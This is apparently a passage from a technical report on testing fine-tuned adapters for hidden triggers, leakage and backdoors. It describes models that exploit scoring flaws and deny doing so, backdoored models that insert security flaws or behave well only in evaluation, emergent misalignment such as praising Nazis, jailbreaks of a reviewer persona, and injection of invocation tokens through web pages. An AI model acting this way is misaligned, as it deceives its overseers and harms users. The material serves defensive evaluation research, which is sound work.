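At q = 1 the adapter works at full strength, and at q = 0 only the base model is left. Wang and colleagues varied q for a DPO adapter with the age bias. Its firing rate was 72% at q = 1 and 74% to 76% at q = 0.9 and 0.8, a difference well within the noise of 50 test vignettes. Leakage didn't change either. The firing rate fell below their 60% cut-off only at q = 0.6 and under. As they lowered q, medical accuracy recovered from 82% to as much as 97% of the base model's.

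The trigger can still work when the adapter is weakened because the model has to choose one option. If the trigger pushes the model much further towards aggressive treatment than is needed for it to choose that option, the push can shrink by a fifth without changing the answer. On ordinary questions, the adapter presumably changes answers where the model was nearly undecided, so even a small reduction in the adapter's strength restores some of the original answers.

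This adapter may be a favourable example. Wang and colleagues also show one curve each for the race and gender biases, and in both, firing barely declined down to a strength of 0.6. At full strength, 14 of 18 race adapters and 12 of 18 gender adapters had passed the cut-offs for firing and leakage. If all of these had kept passing down to 0.6, at least 56 scaled versions of the race adapters and 48 of the gender adapters would have passed, but only 24 and 21 did. Many adapters may have been only just above the cut-off at full strength.

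Scaling is still worth trying, because it takes only a few more test runs. The scaled adapters that passed had the best overall preservation for all three biases, though for gender the gain over full strength (98.3% against 98.0%) is within the margin of error. A developer who chooses q this way should choose it on one set of prompts and report results on another.

### Traces on unrelated text

A model's internal state can change even where its output doesn't. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) looked for such changes in models trained on a single narrow subject. They gave the trained model and its base model the same unrelated text, then subtracted the base model's internal state from the trained model's at the first few tokens. The average difference often revealed the subject of the training. When they amplified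 this difference and added it to the model's internal state as it wrote, the model often showed the planted behaviour.

Wang and colleagues measured this by averaging the difference over 10,000 passages of web text, translating it into 20 candidate words for each of the first five positions, and having a language model count the words related to the training objective. For the cake organism trained only on synthetic documents, 22.5% of the words were related, including "Cooking", "Ingredient" and "recipe". Yet judged by its output, this organism is one of the best preserved in the collection. It matches the base model on MMLU, its chat score is 0.1 lower, and the judge did no better than chance at identifying its solutions.

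Some adapters show few such traces. For the cake organisms trained on conversations or with DPO, at most 0.13% of the words were related to cakes, and for the medical adapters, the averages were around 1% or less. A low figure is weaker evidence than a high one, because the translation into words may fail and the judge checks only for the known training objective. Minder and colleagues found that mixing unrelated data into the training weakens the traces. This worked for some of the organisms that favour Italian food. With synthetic documents, their share of related words fell from 4.6% to 0.3%. With the cake documents, however, the share rose slightly, to 25.2%.

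Africa and Holmes's results suggest that an internal shift of this kind may contribute to leakage. But a trace can be clear even when there is little leakage, since Szablewski and colleagues' trained organisms rarely showed their quirks on control prompts.

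## Adapters that are switched off until called

The adapters examined so far are always loaded, and only their training keeps them from changing the model's behaviour without the trigger. In another design, the software that runs the model leaves the adapter out of the computation until a fixed sequence of tokens calls it. This makes it possible to prove that the adapter has no effect before the call.

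### Activated LoRA

In *Activated LoRA*, Greenewald, Lastras and colleagues (2025) proposed such a design to save computing time. At each layer, a language model turns every token into three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. It compares each token's query with the keys of that token and all earlier ones, and uses the result to mix their values. Later tokens don't change a token's key or value, so the software can store both as the text grows.

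An ordinary adapter changes the keys and values of every token. If the base model has answered a question and an adapter then has to check the answer, the software must process the whole conversation again. Activated LoRA avoids this:

1. The base model reads the conversation and writes its answer, and the software stores the keys and values.
2. The software appends a short invocation sequence. For an adapter that rates how likely the answer is to be correct, this is four tokens that open a turn for a speaker called "certainty".
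3. The model reuses the stored keys and values for everything before the call.
4. From the call onwards, it uses the adapted weights to read the rest of the prompt and write the rating, a digit from 0 to 9.

If the adapter switches on at token s, then the key of token i is

key = Wxᵢ for i < s

key = (W + BA)xᵢ for i ≥ s

Queries and values follow the same rule, with their own matrices. *Efficient Multi-Adapter LLM Serving via Cross-Model KV-Cache Reuse with Activated LoRA* (Li, Greenewald and colleagues, 2025) builds the method into vLLM, a widely used program for serving models. On 65,000-token prompts, the checking step ran up to 58 times faster than with an ordinary adapter.

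### Why text before the call needs no sampling

Greenewald and colleagues prove layer by layer that the adapter leaves every internal number before the call unchanged. In the first layer, a token before the call has the same input and weights as in the base model, so its query, key and value are the same. The model mixes in values only from earlier tokens, which are also unchanged, so the layer's output is the same too. That output is the input to the second layer, so the same reasoning applies there and in every later layer.

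The proof doesn't depend on what A and B contain, so it covers badly trained and malicious adapters. It also covers every possible text. If a request contains no call, the base model produces the whole reply, so the leakage rate is zero, whereas sampling could only put an upper bound on it.

The software must still implement the rule correctly. In the version by Li and colleagues, vLLM computes both the base output and the adapted output for each token. It multiplies the base output by 1 before the call and by 0 afterwards, does the reverse with the adapted output, and adds the two. Before the call, the result is therefore the unchanged base output. A tester can check the implementation by comparing the stored keys and values with the base model's on a few texts, since a misplaced switch would probably show up in almost any text. Tiny rounding differences can remain, as they can between two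 runs of the base model.

### A second persona

In *Split Personality Training*, Dietz, Wale and colleagues (2026) use an adapter to give a model a second, honest persona that reviews the model's replies. The main model first answers with the adapter off. The software then adds a special token and a short instruction to review the reply, and the persona writes a review that ends in PASS or FAIL.

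They tried this on a model organism based on Llama-3.3-70B. It exploits invented flaws in how its training was scored, for instance by mentioning countries' populations where they are irrelevant, and it denies doing so when asked. Because the flaws are fictional, an outside reviewer is unlikely to recognise them.

In the masked variant, the adapter is off for every token before the special token, as in Activated LoRA, so the persona works from the same internal states that produced the reply. In the unmasked variant, the software processes the conversation again with the adapter on throughout, which alters those states. Neither variant can change the reply, because the main model finished it before the adapter was switched on.

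The table gives the results on replies of which half exploit a flaw. The last column averages the two before it.

| Adapter | Source of the training replies | Exploits flagged | Clean replies passed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmasked | Ordinary Llama | 96.6% | 95.3% | 96.0% |
| Unmasked | The organism | 96.3% | 95.6% | 96.0% |
| Masked | Ordinary Llama | 78.0% | 91.5% | 84.8% |
| Masked | The organism | 96.6% | 78.0% | 87.3% |

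Without an adapter, the organism never admitted an exploit, and an ordinary Llama that reviewed the same replies had an accuracy of 72.2%.

The masked adapters did worse in both comparisons, by 11.2 and 8.7 points. The size of the gap is uncertain because Dietz and colleagues trained each adapter only once and reported its result with the best of two to four instructions. For the adapters trained on the organism's replies, changing the instruction alone moved accuracy by up to nine points.

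A real gap is plausible because an unmasked adapter can change the keys of earlier tokens, for example to make suspicious passages easier to find when the review begins, whereas a masked adapter must use the keys the base model computed. Greenewald and colleagues give a similar explanation for why Activated LoRA sometimes needs a higher rank than an ordinary adapter.

They found no consistent loss of accuracy, however. Across seven tasks and four models, Activated LoRA scored an average of 0.6 points lower than ordinary adapters, which was not a significant difference. The two may still differ in accuracy, since a 90% confidence interval for the average difference, calculated from the 28 pairs of results, runs from about −5.5 to +4.4 points. Individual results differed far more. On Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy at rewriting Hindi sentences was 86% with the ordinary adapter and 35% with Activated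 LoRA, while accuracy at writing questions about social situations was 52% with the ordinary adapter and 89% with Activated LoRA. Each of these tests has about 650 items, so the choice of items can't explain such large gaps, and some of the training runs probably went badly.

Dietz and colleagues suggest, but haven't tested, a hybrid that might avoid the trade-off. It would reserve some neurons for the persona and keep them inactive while the main model runs. During a review, these neurons could carry extra information about the earlier text without altering the main ones.

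### What the proof leaves open

PEFT, a library of adapter methods, recognises a call by looking for the last occurrence of the invocation tokens in the prompt. According to Hugging Face's documentation, this can fail when the tokeniser merges part of the invocation sequence with neighbouring text. For example, suppose the sequence is "bc", stored as the tokens "b" and "c". If the tokeniser also has a token for "ab", it will split "abc" into "ab" and "c", and PEFT won't find the sequence. Hugging Face therefore recommends a sequence that starts and ends with special tokens, which never merge with the text around them. A missed call presumably leaves the adapter off, which lowers the firing rate but causes no leakage.

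A false call is worse. In the pipelines that Li and colleagues describe, the operator's program decides which requests go to the adapter, so typing the sequence into a request for the base model does not activate the adapter. But an operator could instead send every request to the adapter and rely on the sequence to switch it on. Anyone who can put those tokens in a prompt could then call the adapter, including someone who writes a web page that the model reads. Special tokens prevent this only if the software does not create them from users' text or from documents, so the tester should try to insert them by both routes. Greenewald and colleagues mention that the base model could also call an adapter by writing the sequence itself, but they didn't try this. The rate at which it did so at the wrong moment would be a leakage rate, and measuring it would require sampling.

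The proof also holds only if the software running the adapter keeps it off until the invocation tokens appear. vLLM identifies an Activated LoRA by a field in the adapter's configuration file that lists those tokens. The matrices have the same form as an ordinary adapter's, so a program that ignored the field would presumably apply them from the first token. PEFT does not allow such an adapter to be merged into the base model, because merged weights would affect every token.

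After the call, the model uses the adapted weights for everything it writes. If the base model is to continue the conversation, the software has to discard the keys and values from the call onwards and recompute them with the base model. Otherwise, the adapter's internal states will influence the next answer.

Even when this is done correctly, the adapter's output can still affect the base model. One of the pipelines Li and colleagues tested passes the adapters' evaluations back to the base model. A wrong evaluation could therefore make the model's next answer worse, even though its weights are unchanged. Dietz and colleagues prevent this by removing the adapter's review from the conversation before the next turn.

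The proof also doesn't show that the adapter does its job, so that needs ordinary testing. If 1% of replies exploited a flaw, then at the rates in the table, about 18% of the flags from the unmasked adapter trained on the organism's replies would be correct. Its masked counterpart flags 22% of clean replies, so only about 4% of its flags would be correct.

Although the adapter is off until it is called, earlier text can still influence it. Dietz and colleagues used Petri, an automated auditing tool, to look for conversations in which the main model wrote something harmful and the persona still passed it. In 30 attempts aimed only at the main model, the persona never passed a harmful response. When Petri targeted the persona directly, it succeeded after about four attempts on average, mostly with role-play about hypnosis. Adding a sentence about noticing a jailbreak to the review instruction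 stopped all 50 further attempts on Qwen3-32B, but none of the five variations they tried protected Gemma-3-27B.

### An adapter in a single layer

The rank-one adapters that respond to codes are always on, so only part of the model's computation is guaranteed to match the base model's. Each adapter modifies one matrix in layer 42. For any given text, everything up to and including that matrix's input is exactly the same as in the base model, even after the trigger. A tester can therefore calculate how strongly the adapter would respond at each token by running only the base model.

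The output has no such guarantee, because the change passes through the remaining layers. Once the change makes the model choose a different word, that word becomes part of the text, and the earlier layers then receive a different input too.

### Adapters that choose when to apply themselves

An invocation sequence is useful only if somebody knows when to call the adapter. Zindari, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Adapt*, want the adapter to work this out from the input. They argue that an ordinary adapter has no mechanism for turning off on inputs where the model should behave as before, and they illustrate the problem with a simple linear model. Half of its inputs need a correction Mx, and the other half need none. The best fixed correction is

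Δ = M S₁ (S₁ + S₂)⁻¹

where S₁ and S₂ describe how the inputs of each kind are spread over the possible directions. If the two are equal, Δ is ½M. The inputs that need the correction get only half of it, and those that should stay the same get half a correction too.

By the same formula, this conflict disappears if the two kinds of input lie along perpendicular directions, because a fixed matrix can then apply M in full to one kind and not at all to the other. Real models can come close to this, since the layers before the adapter may represent inputs with and without the trigger quite differently. The code adapters also apply a fixed correction, but they never fired on random codes, so a fixed adapter doesn't have to do noticeable damage.

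The proposed remedy, DISeL, multiplies each of the adapter's r directions by a gate between 0 and 1:

output = Wx + B G(x) A x

gateᵢ = 1 / (1 + exp(−(wᵢ · x + bᵢ)))

Here G(x) is a diagonal matrix of gates. Training starts with the gates nearly closed (a bias of −3 alone gives a value of about 0.05) and opens them where that improves performance on the new task.

Zindari and colleagues trained Llama 2-7B on mathematics and measured its average accuracy on 14 benchmarks outside mathematics. With DISeL, the average stayed within about half a point of the base model's at every rank from 16 to 256, while accuracy on a mathematics test reached about 60%. With an ordinary adapter, the average fell by about one point at rank 16 and by roughly five at the largest ranks. DISeL therefore offers little advantage at rank 16, which Lelle used for many adapters, as did Wang and colleagues.

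The gates are only partly selective. In the late layers of the mathematics adapter, they averaged 0.41 on mathematics and 0.23 on general text. In a similar adapter for programming, trained on Mistral-7B, the late-layer averages were 0.33 on code and 0.31 on general text, yet its scores on other benchmarks also stayed close to the base model's. Some of the benefit may therefore come from weakening the adapter everywhere, although the code inputs had the most fully open gates. Comparing DISeL with an ordinary adapter scaled down by a constant factor would show how much the selectivity adds.

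These gates never close completely, because the function that produces them always returns a value above zero. Zindari and colleagues acknowledge that DISeL doesn't guarantee that the model keeps all its abilities. They also describe an earlier design, Gated LoRA, whose gates use a function that returns exactly zero for negative inputs. If every gate were zero throughout a prompt, the model would compute exactly what the base model does, and a tester could confirm this by looking at the gates. The tester would have to check each prompt separately, because the gates might open on the next one.

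## Triggers that nobody planted

In most of the experiments so far, somebody chose the trigger, even if the adapter learned a wider or narrower one. But training can tie a behaviour to features of the prompt that nobody thought about, such as the topic of the training examples or the format of their answers. An adapter can then pass every standard test and still behave very differently when one of those features is present.

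### Emergent misalignment

Most of the evidence concerns harmful behaviour. In 2025, Betley and other researchers trained GPT-4o to write insecure code without warning the user. The model then praised Nazis, lied and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming. The researchers called this emergent misalignment, where misalignment means behaviour at odds with human values.

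Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, describe the effect as broad but variable from one test question to the next. The effect also depends on the starting model. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) applied the same insecure-code training to versions of a model saved at different points in its original training, and some became more misaligned while others became slightly safer.

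Betley's group had already noticed that prompts resembling a coding task raised GPT-4o's rate of misaligned answers from 20% to 65%. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) studied what they call conditional misalignment, the misalignment that still appears with such cues after a developer has removed the general effect. They tested three remedies: mixing harmless data into the harmful data, training on harmless data afterwards, and inoculation, in which a prompt during training requests or excuses the bad behaviour.

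Most of their experiments use GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which they trained through OpenAI's interface. OpenAI doesn't give customers the new weights, so it isn't known whether this training produced small adapters. They repeated several experiments with low-rank adapters that they trained for DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-32B.

The basic test has eight open questions, such as how to make a quick buck, with 100 answers to each. GPT-4o rates every answer from 0 to 100 for alignment with human values, and an answer below 30 counts as misaligned. Incoherent answers don't count at all.

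### Poisoned fish

For the first remedy, Dubiński and colleagues generated recipes for 3,000 fish and seafood dishes, each with a poisonous ingredient, and safe recipes for 3,000 other dishes. They mixed the two so that poisoned recipes made up 10%, 20% or 30% of the training data. None of the mixtures contained a safe fish recipe. They then asked the eight questions in a plain version and in a version with a sea theme. For GPT-4o with 20% poisoned recipes, they highlight three of the eight:

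| Sea-themed question | Misaligned answers | Plain version |
|---|---|---|
| Being bored on a fishing trip | 8.7% | 0% |
| Making a quick buck in the maritime industry | 4.3% | 0% |
| Choosing historical guests for a seafood dinner | 1.4% | 0% |

This model also did as well as the original GPT-4o on TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common falsehoods. Models with general emergent misalignment score much lower. A model that misbehaves when someone mentions fishing would therefore have passed two standard checks.

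The individual rates are based on very few answers. If each comes from a single trained model, 1.4% is one answer and 4.3% is three or four. Only the fishing trip question differs from its plain version by more than chance could easily explain. The average rates are better evidence, because they were higher for the sea-themed questions at all three mixtures in both GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. But the zero rate on plain questions doesn't extend to GPT-4.1, which gave misaligned answers to several of them even when trained on only 10% poisoned recipes.

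The scoring also leaves out some harm. Dubiński and colleagues discarded answers that were recipes unless the question had asked for one, so they would not have counted a poisoned dish suggested for the seafood dinner. The rates therefore measure how far the harm had spread beyond recipes. A tester interested in all changed behaviour would have to count the recipes too.

### Insecure code among ordinary chats

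The fish recipes look much like the safe ones, but in a second experiment the harmful data was insecure code and the harmless data was helpful chat. Dubiński and colleagues asked the eight questions without a system prompt, and again with one containing instructions to fill in a template and format the answer as a Python string. That prompt contains no request for harm, and GPT-4o without the extra training gave no misaligned answers with it.

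| Model | No system prompt, any mixture up to 90% insecure code | Python format, 20% insecure code | Python format, 90% insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | below 0.4% | 22.3% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | below 2.1% | 31.2% | 43.3% |

A tester who asked only the plain questions would have accepted a GPT-4o model whose training data was 90% insecure code. Other hints of programming also raised the rate, including a note that the user is a professional Python programmer. The low-rank adapters for DeepSeek-V3.1 followed the same pattern, both with insecure code and with bad security advice in its place. For the adapters trained on bad advice, the cue was a request to explain things to a complete beginner.

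Dubiński and colleagues suggest that a model can fit harmful coding examples by shifting its behaviour everywhere or only in contexts like those of the examples. Diluting the training data with harmless chats removes the general shift, because a model that has become generally malicious will predict those chats badly. The narrower shift remains because none of the chats looks like a coding task.

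The averages in the table also hide opposite trends on some questions. Under the Python prompt, the average rate rises steadily with the share of insecure code, but on some questions, including one that offers the model a single wish, the rate peaks at an intermediate share and then falls. To check this, Dubiński and colleagues trained six models at each of three shares, and the confidence intervals at the peak and the trough don't overlap. A developer who halved the share of insecure code because the average improved could make the answers to such a question worse.

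### Harmless training afterwards

A developer may discover the problem only after training. Dubiński and colleagues took models trained entirely on insecure code and trained them further on up to 10,000 ordinary chats. GPT-4o then gave almost no misaligned answers to the plain questions, but with the Python prompt 0.41% of its answers were misaligned, about ten times the rate without it.

That is a weak result for GPT-4o, since 0.41% is only about ten of the 2,400 answers from three trained models (800 each). The further training removed nearly all the misaligned answers, which coding prompts had produced 65% of the time before any repair. The pattern recurred in GPT-4.1 and in the DeepSeek adapters, where the Python prompt still drew out misaligned answers after about 43,000 chats. So a trace of the old behaviour can survive a lot of harmless training, though it may be faint.

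### Prompts that excuse the behaviour

Developers who use inoculation already expect the training prompt to act as a trigger. The unplanned part is how many other prompts also work.

The original study found no emergent misalignment in models trained on a version of the data in which the user requests insecure code as teaching material. Dubiński and colleagues put the eight questions to GPT-4.1 models trained on this version, adding a note that the user is preparing a class and that the answer will not intentionally contain errors. On average, 7.1% of the answers were misaligned, compared with almost none without the note. Models trained on secure code stayed near zero even with the note. For GPT-4o the rate was 0.3%, so the trigger doesn't appear in every model trained on the data.

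In another version, every insecure-code example came with the system prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant". The GPT-4.1 models trained on these examples also gave misaligned answers when the system prompt described the model as "maximally truth-seeking". The original model and models trained on secure code did not give such answers under that prompt, so the prompt alone does not cause them.

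*Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025), by some of the same researchers, describes a dataset of 90 questions with answers that fit Adolf Hitler's biography, such as Wagner for favourite composer, and 3,000 ordinary examples. The 90 answers share a distinctive format. GPT-4.1 trained on this data gives its name as Hitler 31% of the time when the question asks for that format, and behaves normally otherwise. In this example of weird generalisation, the model has picked up Hitler's identity and some of his views from answers that are individually harmless.

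Dubiński and colleagues retrained ten models on the data with an inoculation prompt, "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Inoculation worked in nine, which then rarely or never claimed to be Hitler without a system prompt, even in the distinctive format. Those nine made the claim almost every time when the inoculation prompt was restored, and at substantial rates under the opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters". With "When roleplaying, be funny!", the rate was 0% in some models and as high as 90% in others.

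The last of these prompts is a doubtful example of an accidental trigger. It also raised the rate from 31% to 69% in models trained without inoculation, so it may bring out the persona whether or not it resembles the training prompt. The inoculation prompt lowered the rate in those models to zero, so training clearly turned it into a trigger.

A different inoculation prompt, about answering as a well-known 20th-century person might, produced a much narrower trigger. Deleting either "well-known" or "20th-century" stopped the Hitler replies, though some complete paraphrases still triggered them. A developer who had tested only one of the two prompts would have misjudged how inoculation generalises.

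Low-rank adapters can also acquire unintended triggers of this kind. In *Don't Inoculate Everything*, Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026) trained some to give dangerous medical advice only when given both an inoculation prompt and a password. With both, 71.0% of answers to unrelated questions were misaligned. Under an ordinary helpful-assistant prompt the rate was 12.2%, and adding the password to that prompt raised it to 25.0%. On medical questions, the password raised the average danger score from 25 to 55 out of 100. The password had become a partial trigger even without the inoculation prompt, although it had little effect under the ordinary prompt in adapters trained on financial or extreme-sports advice.

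### The model's own answers

These accidental triggers are weaker when the training answers resemble what the model would have written anyway. Dubiński and colleagues tested this by training models on false answers to trivia questions, with an inoculation prompt that asked for false answers. The answers came either from the model itself, which is called on-policy training, or from another model. The table gives the share of misaligned answers to the eight questions with the inoculation prompt restored.

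| Model | Trained on another model's answers | Trained on its own answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 21.6% | 11.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 (low-rank adapter) | 18.4% | 2.1% |
| Qwen3-32B (low-rank adapter) | 16.1% | 15.1% |

Training GPT-4.1 on its own answers also removed the misalignment that prompts with a similar or opposite meaning had caused. Qwen hardly benefited, possibly because of how the experiment selected answers. Dubiński and colleagues discarded every answer that was longer than eight words or contained a word beginning with "s", so even Qwen's own answers may not have been typical of it. In a later experiment, they ranked answers from five models by the probability Qwen assigned them. Training on the most probable answers gave a rate of 2.7%, and training on those ranked fourth gave 15.8%.

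Including the reasoning that led to each false answer cut DeepSeek's rate by about half, from 6.3% when Dubiński and colleagues deleted the reasoning to 3.1% when they kept it. Those answers had at least 20 words. Training on answers of at most eight words gave a rate of 18.4%, but most of the difference between that and 3.1% probably has a cause other than the reasoning. Including the reasoning didn't help Qwen, whose rate stayed at 17.0%.

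Some prompts that resemble the inoculation prompt are harmless. Dymkiewicz and colleagues repeated one of the Qwen experiments and found 3 misaligned answers in 721 under the similarly worded prompt, about as few as in the original. A developer can also train against a known trigger. In *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026) restored the inoculation prompt and trained three models to answer as they would without it. Misalignment fell to nearly zero under that prompt and also fell under paraphrases of it.

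### Triggers missing from the training data

All the cues so far have some visible connection to the training examples. The trigger for an inductive backdoor never appears in those examples. The model infers a general condition from them and applies it to a case they don't include.

*Topology-Conditioned Backdoors* (2026) tested this with a trigger that the researchers planted. They trained a model to insert security flaws into code when the prompt contained signs that it was working alongside other AI agents. They left five kinds of sign out of the training data, including messages between agents in a log file and code changes made by bots. When prompts contained these signs, the model still inserted flaws 97.6% of the time according to one automatic checker and 66% according to another. A model trained on a narrower range of signs did so only 18.5% of the time according to the first checker.

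The broader training set was also larger, so the variety of signs may not be the only reason for the difference. But the main result held in a second base model and with a new random seed. In both cases, the behaviour appeared on every prompt with an unseen sign and on none where the model was working alone.

An accidental trigger could presumably widen in the same way, though this experiment doesn't show that. If it can, a tester who searches the training data for unusual words and tries each one will miss some triggers. The test prompts also have to express the idea that the training examples share in ways that none of the examples do.

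### Small rates and artificial data

Rates of 0.41% or 1.4% may seem too low to matter, and Dubiński and colleagues accept that their experiments are a toy setting, but they point out that all three remedies are in real use. Although few developers would knowingly train on thousands of poisoned recipes, they combine data from many teams and suppliers, often in different formats, so a harmful subset can easily carry its own cue. Harmless chat data is readily available for further training, and Anthropic has used inoculation in training its Claude models. Dubiński and colleagues also cite an Anthropic experiment in which safety training on chats removed misalignment from chat tests, but up to 70% of it remained on some tests where the model carried out tasks as an agent.

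This is a good reply to the charge that standard tests would catch such problems in practice, but it is weaker evidence of how often users would meet them. The eight questions are meant to draw out bad answers, and few users would ask for thoughts on ruling the world formatted as a Python string. The 22.3% is strong evidence that a trigger exists, but estimating how often a programmer would get a malicious answer would require testing ordinary programming requests. The remedies also reduced misalignment overall, and Dubiński and colleagues still consider them worth using if developers know their limits.

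The use of hosted models matters less than it might seem, because the experiments on dilution, later training and inoculation have counterparts with a known adapter, though the recipe experiment does not. Low rank doesn't seem to offer much protection. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) found that the rate at which a trained persona appears in new domains can often be predicted from its rate in the training domain, and that low-rank training largely preserves this relationship. Methods that reduced the spread generally did so by making the model learn the persona less well.

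### Building test prompts from the training data

When nobody has named a trigger, a tester who has the training data can look there for candidates. The experiments suggest checking at least the topic (fish), the answer format (a Python string), the system prompt, the stated purpose (teaching a class) and the audience (a beginner). For each feature, the tester makes matched pairs by adding it to the standard questions without changing their meaning. If training used a system prompt, the test set should also include its negation and some prompts that share only a few words with it.

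The system prompt deserves particular attention if it was unusual. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, trained 120 models, covering four behaviours under 15 system prompts each for two base models. They measured how narrowly each behaviour stayed with its prompt:

narrowness = rate under the training prompt − average rate under other prompts

Behaviour learned under "You are a helpful assistant" spread widely, so an ordinary test would have a good chance of finding it. Before training, Zhao and colleagues also measured how far each prompt moved the model's internal state from its usual one. The further a prompt moved it, the more the behaviour tended to be confined to that prompt (a correlation of 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama-3.1-8B). Finding no change in behaviour on standard prompts is therefore least reassuring when the training prompt moved the model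 far from its usual state.

The latest dataset may not be enough to predict whether a behaviour will depend on a trigger. Training a model to mention goblins without a system prompt, before training it to do so under a particular one, reduced the average narrowness of the second training from 63.5 to 4.8 points. The tester should therefore also ask about earlier rounds of training.

Researchers need to report results separately for each question and each cue. In one of the classroom experiments by Dubiński and colleagues, 8.0% of GPT-4.1's answers were misaligned on average. The rate was 30.4% for a question about gender roles, 16.5% for the question about a wish and 14.4% for the one about ruling the world. The other five questions averaged about 0.5%, so a test using only those five would have found almost no misalignment.

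Reporting by question leaves fewer answers behind each figure. If none of a hundred answers is misaligned, the true rate could still be as high as about 3% by the same bound as for leakage, which is roughly twice the rate for the seafood dinner.

False alarms also become more common. Eight questions with five cues make 40 combinations. If the tester collects 100 answers for each combination and the judge wrongly marks one answer in 200 as misaligned, about 16 of the 40 will have at least one answer marked as misaligned, even if the adapter has changed nothing. Before calling a cue a trigger, the tester should collect fresh answers to the suspicious combinations from both the adapted model and the base model.

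## Why testing prompts cannot rule out other triggers

Test prompts built from the training data cover only the cues the tester noticed there. Random prompts can contain a trigger nobody has thought of, but only if it is common enough to appear in the sample.

### What a clean sample leaves open

Suppose a tester draws 10,000 prompts at random from ordinary traffic, and the adapter never shows the target behaviour. A second trigger may still exist, for three reasons:

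1. The sample limits only the average rate of the behaviour over the source of the prompts. By the zero-case bound, that average is at most about 0.03%.
2. An input that makes up a small share of the source adds little to the average, even if the behaviour always follows it. If a share w of prompts contains the second trigger and nothing else fires, the average rate is just w.
3. Nothing forces w to be large. The trigger may occur in one prompt in a million, or be a string that no ordinary user has ever typed.

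A clean sample is therefore compatible with a trigger that works every time. If one prompt in a million contains the trigger, the chance that none of the 10,000 does is

(1 − 0.000001)^10,000 = 99.0%

The tester would need about three million prompts for a 95% chance of including it even once.

The clean sample is also very weak evidence against such a trigger. Suppose the tester thought beforehand that one in ten adapters from this source had a hidden trigger this rare. A clean adapter always passes the test and one with the trigger passes 99% of the time, so a pass should lower the tester's estimate only from 10% to 9.9%. Knowing who trained the adapter, and on what data, could easily change the estimate more.

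A trigger that is rare in tests can still matter in use. A service that handles 100 million prompts a day would receive about 100 with this trigger, and *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) notes that large-scale use can make low-probability events eventually certain. Someone who knows the trigger can also use it deliberately. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that has an outside company train its loan classifier. The bank tests the classifier on a random sample of applications and finds it accurate. The company then sells applicants a tiny change to the requested amount that guarantees approval.

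Testing can expose a broad trigger. The Qwen filter with 50 mislabelled injections responded to almost any RFC citation, so a test set of injections with a few such citations would have exposed it. But some triggers are much narrower, and the tester doesn't know beforehand which kind to expect.

### Families small enough to exhaust

Testing can show whether a family of inputs contains other triggers if the family is small enough to test in full, as with the 1,000 three-digit codes. Testing every code is more reliable than sampling, because 1,000 random draws with replacement would miss any particular code 37% of the time.

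De Schamphelaere and colleagues did not test every wrong code. They tested each code adapter on the fifteen other codes, at most 27 neighbours (a code has only 27) and at most 36 random codes. That is at most 78 of the 999 wrong codes, which leaves at least 921 untested for each adapter. Trying each of these in just one sentence would take about four times as many prompts as each adapter received.

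The result would hold only for the tested codes in the tested sentence. The adapter might still respond to another code in a different sentence, or to a code written out in words. One reply per code isn't enough either, unless the tester takes the most likely word at every step or calculates the probability of the payload directly.

Families quickly become too large. The table assumes a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens and hardware that processes 1,000 short prompts per second.

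| Family, in one fixed sentence | Members | Time to try all |
|---|---|---|
| Three-digit codes | 1,000 | 1 second |
| Single tokens | 150,000 | 2.5 minutes |
| Two-token strings | 22.5 billion | 260 days |
| Three-token strings | 3.4 quadrillion | 107,000 years |

Testing every token individually takes little enough compute to do routinely. It would catch one-word triggers that the tokeniser encodes as one token, provided they work in the chosen sentence.

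### Training against the prompts that testers find

Adversarial training means finding prompts that cause bad behaviour and training the model to behave well on them. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and other researchers tried this on language models with planted backdoors. According to the survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), the backdoors could survive supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning from human feedback and adversarial training. In some cases, adversarial training taught the models to recognise their real trigger more precisely. They then behaved well in evaluation but still misbehaved when the trigger appeared.

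A clean test is harder to interpret after the developer has trained the model on the prompts that used to fail. The model should then do well on similar prompts whether the backdoor has gone or has only become narrower. Fresh random prompts avoid that bias but still miss rare triggers.

Later work has had more success at removing backdoors, so they don't always persist as they did in *Sleeper Agents*. *Backdoor Collapse* (2025) reports a method for eliminating unknown backdoors that lowered the average firing rate to 5.9% on Mistral-7B, 2.9% on Llama-3-8B and 4.4% on Qwen-2.5-7B. The triggers were a word, a sentence and a paragraph. But these figures are for known triggers, so a user can't tell from them whether the method has removed a backdoor whose trigger nobody has identified.

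Detectors that examine the model's internal state while it reads a prompt have also improved, though unevenly. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) compared a new method with several older ones, scoring each on how reliably it ranked prompts with the trigger above ordinary ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. With a simple trigger modelled on *Sleeper Agents*, the new method and the older ones based on internal states all scored above 0.94 once the model had learned the backdoor well. With a more complex trigger that depended on context, two of the older methods scored close to chance, while the new one was almost perfect.

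### Backdoors that no feasible test can find

The sampling argument concerns random prompts. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, in some settings, a tester can do no better by choosing prompts cleverly or by studying the weights.

Their first result applies to any classifier and to a tester who can only run it (black-box access). A malicious trainer adds a hidden check for a digital signature, the kind of code that proves who sent a message. Anyone with the secret key can slightly alter any input so that it carries a valid signature, and the classifier then gives the answer they want. A tester without the key cannot feasibly find even one input on which the original and altered classifiers differ, even by choosing inputs freely and running both classifiers on each. Seeing some signed inputs doesn't enable the tester to make a new one. The proof assumes that nobody can forge the signatures,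 as does much of internet security.

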